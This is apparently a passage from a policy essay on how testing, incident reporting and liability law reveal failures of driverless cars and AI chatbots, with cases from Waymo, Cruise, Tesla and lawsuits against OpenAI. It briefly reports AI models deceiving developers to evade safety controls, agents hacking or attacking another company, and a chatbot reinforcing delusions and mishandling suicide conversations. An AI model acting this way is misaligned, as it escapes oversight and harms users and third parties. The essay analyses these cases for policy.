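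An incident is also weaker evidence of carelessness when the model is more widely used. Suppose a careful developer's model does something flagrant once in a billion conversations, and a careless developer's model does so a hundred times as often. Over two billion conversations, the careful developer has an 86% chance of at least one such incident, and the careless developer is practically certain to have one. Knowing that an incident has happened therefore barely helps to tell them apart, but counting the incidents would, because the careful developer should expect about two and the careless one about 200.

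Ramakrishnan allows for this, since he calls a malfunction powerful but not conclusive evidence, which the developer can still rebut. A credible count would often be the best rebuttal. The doctrine could therefore encourage developers to keep both kinds of record, although a developer with a bad count would have a strong reason not to produce it.

### What hundreds of millions of miles show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.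 Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Geistfeld's standard is harder to meet because it requires half the human rate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing a system has half as many deaths as a human baseline of 1.42 per 100 million miles would take about 422 million miles without a death. The paper doubles this to 844 million as a safety margin. No company could drive that far before launch, so the test has to use more common crashes or simulation and assume that deaths fall as those results improve.

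Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's total. *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human drivers' figures are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

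Insurance claims provide a second comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. The table shows both comparisons. Its intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's small counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
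|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death, 271.3 million miles | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Crashes with any injury, 271.3 million miles | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crashes that set off an airbag, 271.3 million miles | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Claims for bodily injury, 25.3 million miles | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Claims for property damage, 25.3 million miles | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |

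Chance can't explain these large differences, but a poor benchmark could explain part of them. Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The claims study also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 90% for bodily injury and 86% for property damage.

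Waymo produced the first set of figures and helped produce the second. But it takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes driverless and human-driven cars have, reports that its results agree in direction with those of the crash-rate studies.

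The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it measures average driving, while the standard in negligence law is a *careful* driver. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road in its simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

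Waymo also pools every version of its software. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. But the pooled average describes a series of systems, most of them retired, so a fault in the latest update could go unnoticed for a long time. A single figure can also hide differences between kinds of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of the total, are only 48% below it.

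In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal". That is a fair description of the injury data, at least for the roads where its cars drive, but not of the data on deaths. Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately. At the recent national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 16% of the time. Kalra and Paddock's figure also requires a record with no deaths, which Waymo doesn't have. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

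To learn more about deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method provides much more information about each death than counting does, but it covers only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, and driverless cars might cause other kinds.

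### Cruise and the woman under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

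How safe Cruise's fleet looked in existing data depended on which human drivers it was compared with. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found about 60 for Cruise, 14.1 for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise's rate was therefore about four times the human rate. Two samples of human ride-hail driving from Cruise's reports gave higher rates, 36.2 and 50.5, probably because they counted more minor bumps. Cruise's rate was only about 20% above the higher of these. Neither driverless company had driven more than a million miles in this comparison, which is too few to show much about rare failures.

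None of these figures would have shown what went wrong in October. A table of crashes would list this crash as a single injury crash that someone else had started. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed it for Cruise's lawyers and found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car then pulled over, as it normally did after a minor collision. Pulling over is a terrible choice when someone is under the car, but it is usually safer, and an average over many collisions would probably have favoured it.

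Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%. One investigation found the fault in weeks, whereas ruling it out by driving would have taken between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a crash.

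Regulators almost missed the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise employees met several agencies and played, or tried to play, a video that included it. They didn't mention it aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). More than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

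California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The fines did far less damage than the loss of the permits and of regulators' trust. A developer could conclude that it should report everything promptly, or that knowing less is safer, since Cruise got into trouble for leaving out something its employees knew.

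### A Tesla in Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. His car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

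In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them watching the road, and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted he had been careless. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

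Tesla regularly publishes figures in which its cars crash much less often per mile with Autopilot on than American cars do in general. This comparison is poor because people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't have settled this case, because Tesla could have been careless to let drivers switch Autopilot on where the road was about to end, even if Autopilot could make driving safer on average.

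Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find the package. The lawyers hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla then found its copy on its own servers. Tesla's lawyers called the earlier failure to find it a clumsy mistake and denied hiding anything. The victims' lawyers used the data to show the jury what the car had detected before the impact.

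Whatever the reason for the delay, the victims could prove this part of their case only because they had the wrecked car. A chatbot user would have only the transcript as comparable evidence.

Besides examining a single crash or the fleet's average, investigators can look for several similar crashes. *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wagner 2022) describes a federal investigation of Autopilot that covered 830,000 Teslas. NHTSA opened it because Teslas kept running into emergency vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. The agency had identified 16 such crashes by June 2022, far too few to affect the crash rate of a fleet that size, but they were so similar that coincidence was unlikely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

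### Crash reports and no-blame investigators

NHTSA could look for patterns like this more easily after it issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, and applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, including any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies include less serious crashes of driverless cars in a monthly report.

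The duty to report doesn't depend on fault, and a company can't avoid it by deciding not to investigate. But reports under the order contain very little about causes. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential, and Tesla has often done so. They also don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates unless a company publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

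*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. If rear-end collisions make up 50% of one company's crashes and 25% of human drivers' crashes, how its cars brake or pull away deserves a closer look. The method can't show whether the company is safer overall. It would suit AI incidents well, because outsiders rarely know how many conversations a developer's model has had, but it would need a large set of incidents that developers had reported consistently.

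Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymos illegally driving past while the buses were stopped to let children on or off. The school district counted at least 19 cases. Nobody was hurt, so the cases didn't affect Waymo's excellent injury figures. Waymo recalled its software that December. The cars would have passed a fleet test based on injuries until one of them hit a child, even though a careful driver would have known to stop for the buses.

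Britain has designed a more thorough system. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving these cars. Like air-crash investigators, their job is to find ways to reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions, so they won't depend on what a company chooses to show them in a meeting.

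The Act makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it has a duty to provide, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. Victims don't have to wait for the inspectors to finish, because under a 2018 law the car's insurer normally compensates them first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Separating compensation from the investigation gives a company one less reason to fear the findings, though the insurer may still sue. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

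## What AI laws and bills ask for: tests, incident reports or damages

Britain's law on driverless cars combines a safety standard, quick compensation and inspectors who look for causes. For chatbots and AI agents, lawmakers have mostly relied on one or two of these. The European Union has made it easier for injured people to win damages, while California and New York want reports of serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed almost every combination of the three.

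### Damages in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An older AI model stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it. Software counts as a product, even if people use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

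Careful testing is therefore not a defence by itself, though a developer can cite the results to argue that its model was as safe as the public could expect. According to the explanatory notes in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

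Under the new directive, countries may not cap damages. The old one let them cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million euros. Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot has an identical item, so all the victims of one flaw might have had to share the capped amount.

But the directive leaves out a lot of harm. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all, such as family photos that their AI agent deletes. A company whose servers an agent breaks into therefore has no claim under the directive.

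The man with the sore calf could have trouble too. The notes exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. His lawyers would have to argue that the chatbot's software malfunctioned, not merely that its answer was wrong.

### How the directive treats evidence

Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents that it has to compile for the purpose, though courts protect trade secrets and privileged communications with lawyers. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, including any requirement that it be able to keep logs.

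Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The notes give machine learning as an example and don't require claimants to explain how an AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumptions should make it more expensive for a firm not to test. In the earlier example, a strictly liable firm would pay for a $1 million test only if victims had more than a 40% chance of proving their case without the test's records. If the presumptions raised that chance from 20% to 50%, the average cost of not testing would rise from $2 million to $5 million, and testing would be cheaper, at an average of $4 million.

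But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has. A developer that never investigated a complaint has no report to hand over, and one that investigated through its lawyers may be able to claim privilege, as American companies do after data breaches. Under the notes, a court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat a model's copies as a series, one report showing a defect could help every user who received the same advice, which gives the developer more reason not to commission it.

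Repairs carry less legal risk under the directive than in America, because a safer update isn't enough by itself to show that the previous version was defective. Galasso and Luo found that American device makers delayed safer products partly because victims' lawyers could use a redesign against them. The directive's rule ought to reduce that fear.

The directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but its new wording narrows the defence for software. The relevant time now also includes the period during which the manufacturer controls the product, and a developer that can still send out updates is still in control. Suppose nobody could have found a flaw when a model came out in January, but a university publishes a way to detect it in June. The developer probably can't use the defence for an injury in September. This gives the developer a reason to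 follow other people's research, but still not much reason to do its own.

Countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. A government that wanted AI developers to look for unknown failures could try removing it.

### Europe's abandoned directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would often have presumed that a developer's carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

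In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

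The AI Act gives regulators information by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with simulated attacks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but they don't compensate anyone who is harmed. A revived AI liability directive would matter most to the people and businesses whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

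### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law gives victims a new right to damages.

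| | EU product directive | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and when | The manufacturer pays the victim if a defective product causes harm | The developer pays the state if it breaks the law's duties | The developer pays the state if it breaks the law's duties |
| Maximum | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
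| What testing counts for in court | It can help show that the product was safe enough | No protection from lawsuits, and victims can cite what the developer published | No protection from lawsuits, and victims can cite what the developer published |
| Report after an incident | None | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened |
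| Who sees the facts | The court and the parties, and later anyone who reads an appeal judgment | The state's emergency office, which publishes anonymised summaries | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a developer losing control of its model. A death caused by a model's answer about a blood clot would normally not qualify. The definition also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Weil's plan to charge developers for warning shots depends on someone learning of such incidents.

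The reports are exempt from public records requests. The exemption should make developers more willing to file them, because lawyers can't search them for new cases the way they search the FDA's public reports on medical devices. But it also means outsiders can't check whether the state acts on the reports.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion a year in revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If an honest report were likely to lead to $20 million in lawsuits, a $1 million fine would give the developer little reason to file it. Cruise's fines were also small, but California could suspend the company's permits, whereas AI developers don't need a permit to release a model.

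Both deadlines start when the developer knows about the incident. A serious car crash is hard to miss, but an AI developer may have to read through logs to learn that its model deceived it. A duty to report such incidents can therefore discourage developers from looking for them.

### Liability bills in Congress

The liability bills in Congress differ mainly in how much fault a victim would have to prove. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft in October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It aims to help third parties sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have the least influence over a developer because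 they can't take their business elsewhere.

On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill proposes a fault-based rule for hacking by AI agents and includes criminal penalties.

Accounts differ on what kind of fault Hawley's plan requires. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as liability for "reckless design" by developers and "reckless deployment" by users. Stanciuc said it makes a developer liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence.

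Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that never tested its agents for hacking could say it didn't know of the risk. Under a negligence standard, a court can ask why the developer never tested them.

Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, combines four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect (Drug & Device Law, 2025). According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a victim could also rely on the kind of incident that occurred, without identifying a specific defect. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The bill doesn't prescribe any tests, and its sponsors expect the threat of damages to make developers choose sensible ones.

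### Bills on testing and incident records

Other bills would have the government look for dangers itself or order developers to do so. One by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and that the government could block a release, subject to a challenge in court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

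Their draft would override state AI laws, which could end the reporting duties in California and New York unless Congress replaced them. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte have proposed a replacement, the FRONTIER Act, which combines independent audits and incident reports with a single national standard, according to Capitol Releases. Victims' ability to sue would depend on how such an override is written. An earlier House draft would have displaced state laws on developing AI models but kept ordinary lawsuits, as Hujber reported. It also required third-party audits, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so large developers would have faced both audits and lawsuits.

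Among the bills, one about an emergency "kill switch" for AI would help incident investigators most. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Otherwise, a developer might withdraw the version that caused the harm before anyone outside the company could examine it. A duty to preserve evidence is easier to enforce than a duty to investigate well, because an official can check that the records exist.

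Two witnesses at Hawley's hearing in September 2026 asked for more access than this, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout development. Researchers with that access could investigate strange behaviour before the model reached the public, without depending on the developer to tell them about it.

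### Relying on the law as it stands

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026. But under current law, victims of a software failure usually have to prove that the creators were negligent. Holding creators liable without that proof would take a new statute or new court rulings.

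The gaps are wider for AI agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software acting on its own. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Several companies may also share the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a business that builds an agent on a freely available model, runs it on another company's servers and harms a third company.

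The law professor Paul Ohm has more faith in judges, and told Hawley's hearing that the common law has adapted to new technology for centuries. But he still asked Congress to impose strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents, and to let victims sue under the hacking law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. The European approach of ordering disclosure and presuming a defect is a milder response to the same problem.

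The administration also wants incident reports. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the consequences of not disclosing them were unspecified. Developers will probably report incidents that are about to become public anyway. When deciding whether to report others, they would weigh a vague threat against the definite risk of helping somebody sue them.

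### What a regulator would find out, and when

Suppose a chatbot dismisses breathlessness when a user mentions sport, and this flaw first injures someone in January 2027. What a regulator learns depends on the developer's legal duties.

If the law requires tests before release, the regulator will have a result by then, for example that the chatbot answered 99% of 10,000 medical questions safely. That figure helps compare models, but 10,000 questions are probably too few to reveal a flaw that appears once in a million answers.

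If the law required a report of every serious injury, the regulator could hear about the case by February. It could ask other developers whether their chatbots do the same thing and order a fix while people were still using the model. It would know little about the cause unless someone had investigated, and it couldn't work out a failure rate. Fifty reports from one company and five from another might mean only that the first has more users or is more honest.

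If the law provides only for damages, the regulator may wait years to learn what went wrong. Under the European directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The EU's planned public database will contain only final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, so cases that settle will never appear there. A judgment could easily arrive in 2031, long after the developer had retired the model. The judgment might contain the best account of the failure, since the victim's lawyers would have had the power to demand evidence and a reason to study it, but it would cover only that case.

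The case for damages therefore depends on what developers learn. The prospect of paying damages can lead a company to look for flaws before anyone is hurt, but a regulator can't tell from an absence of lawsuits whether the company looked and found nothing or didn't look.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a safety standard. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls safe harbours the carrot, ordinary lawsuits the stick, and no-fault compensation funds the net.

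The most developed version for AI is policy researcher Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete with each other.

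Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Certifiers could also let developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging. This could help a lot with rare failures. Anaesthetists learned from malpractice files because somebody pooled them from many hospitals, and a certifier could do the same with incidents that each developer has seen only once. A certified developer also knows its legal position, whereas one that takes expensive precautions under negligence may still lose in front of a jury.

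Developers will opt out of a voluntary standard if it demands too much. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, it would choose the basic safety regime, at a total cost of $60 million including its expected losses. If certification removed all liability but required the advanced regime, which costs $50 million, the developer would join and the risk would halve. If certification required the $200 million comprehensive regime, the developer would stay out.

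Ball's narrower protection is worth less. If misuse accounts for half of the risk, a developer certified at the advanced level would still expect to lose $12.5 million of its assets, bringing its total expected cost to $62.5 million. It would be slightly better off with the basic regime and no certificate. Firms that can't pay for a catastrophe gain little from protection against liability for one, so lawmakers may have to make certification compulsory for them.

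Developers that do join may test only to the certified standard. A certifier, like a court, can check a test score more easily than the quality of an investigation. In the earlier example, paying engineers $1 million a year to read odd complaints saved a strictly liable firm $2 million in damages. With full protection, the firm would owe no damages, so the same work would save it nothing.

Ball's version avoids part of this problem because it covers only misuse. The man who asked about his calf didn't misuse the chatbot, so the developer would still have a reason to find out why it failed him. The developer would have less reason to study a new trick that criminals use to get help with fraud, unless the standard already covered it.

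Competition between certifiers could make this worse, since developers would be tempted to pick the least demanding one. Ball expects government oversight to prevent that. Someone would also have to notice when a standard had become too weak, and private lawsuits are one way that happens. In the Cobalt case, a lawyer whose client could sue General Motors paid an engineer to take apart the ignition switch. He would have had no reason to pay for that work if the company had held a certificate that blocked the claim.

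There is little evidence on how large these effects would be. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court created something like a safe harbour for medical devices. Galasso and Luo studied the ruling's effects but didn't measure whether the protected companies put less effort into looking for defects.

Legislators could reduce the risk by making the protection depend on investigating failures as well as passing tests. A developer might lose its protection for any serious incident that it didn't reconstruct and report to its certifier within, for example, 60 days. The certifier would need its own investigators, because this rule would give developers a reason to file a report but not to make it thorough. Ball's list of possible safeguards, which he says is not exhaustive, includes monitoring for illicit requests and government testing before release, but not investigating incidents.

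## AI developers: what lawsuits and incident reports show

No safe harbour protects AI developers yet, so they have to defend their testing in ordinary lawsuits. The court files describe in detail how these companies test their models, but most of this is still allegation. As of early December 2026, no published ruling had decided whether a leading developer tested a chatbot carefully enough.

### A long conversation and a perfect score

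Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present a rival. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. The complaint takes the one-week figure from "reports", so the family will need OpenAI's records or its employees' testimony to prove it.

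OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It says GPT-4o passed thorough testing before release and points to its public scorecard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also argues that Adam broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

A model can score well across many tests and still fail one person badly. One user's family says he was eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT. A good score is weak evidence of how the model would behave in conversations like his unless the tests included similar ones.

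The family argues that they didn't. They infer from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question and one answer per test. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in that format, and 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on conversations with several turns.

If the family is right, this wasn't a one-in-a-million failure that happened to slip through. It was a fairly common failure under conditions the test left out, and a million more single prompts would not have revealed it. (The model would not fail as often in everyday use, because developers pick difficult cases for these tests.)

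The 100 referrals to help are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A model that handles 99% of dangerous messages properly has a 63% chance of mishandling at least one in a hundred, if the risk is independent for each message. The risk probably grows as a conversation continues, since OpenAI wrote on the day of the suit that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family treats that post as an admission that OpenAI had hidden a known flaw, but OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time". If it knew before Adam's death, the family has a much better case for punitive damages. If it didn't, a jury could still ask why it hadn't tested long conversations. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, the conversations alone could be enough evidence for the negligence claim to reach a jury.

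The two sides are in effect investigating the incident in court. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Few people injured by other products have such a complete record of what went wrong.

A developer's records can also show what it could have noticed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that the Raines allege OpenAI comprehensively documented the themes of Adam's conversations but never stopped them. In another suit, the *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions and that OpenAI's automated safety system had detected a problem by August 2025. Monitoring conversations, like investigating incidents, can therefore create evidence against a developer, but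 a jury may also find a developer careless for not monitoring them.

### Suits without a verdict

The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. The case produced an important legal ruling but no finding about how Character.AI tested its chatbot, and what the lawyers learned in discovery may never become public.

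State attorneys general have focused instead on what OpenAI tells the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, cites OpenAI's web page about parental controls and disputes what it says. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states filed separately, but that their suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The state suits have not yet produced findings either.

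A published test score of 100% helps a developer show that it took care in a negligence case, but the same score could hurt it in a case about misleading the public if it knew that the test left out long conversations. The developer could protect itself by publishing what each test doesn't cover, which would also make the scores more useful to everyone else.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another company in July, and calls the attack foreseeable. No court has ruled on that claim. If a court accepts the claim, developers will find it harder to argue that a failure was unforeseeable just because no earlier test had produced it.

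Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing technology companies, announced three more private lawsuits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What changed after the suits

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI announced parental controls the day after the family sued.

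OpenAI had probably started work on parental controls before the Raines sued, since a company can't design them in a day. The suit may have affected only when OpenAI announced them. The most relevant change to its testing certainly came before the suit, because OpenAI published GPT-4o's scores on conversations with several turns 19 days earlier, on 7 August 2025. The Garcia case was already in court by then, so fear of liability could still have contributed to that change.

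Character.AI made a larger change in October 2025, when it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Garcia had sued a year earlier. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to supply information about chatbots and children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors. Parents and newspapers were also pressing the company.

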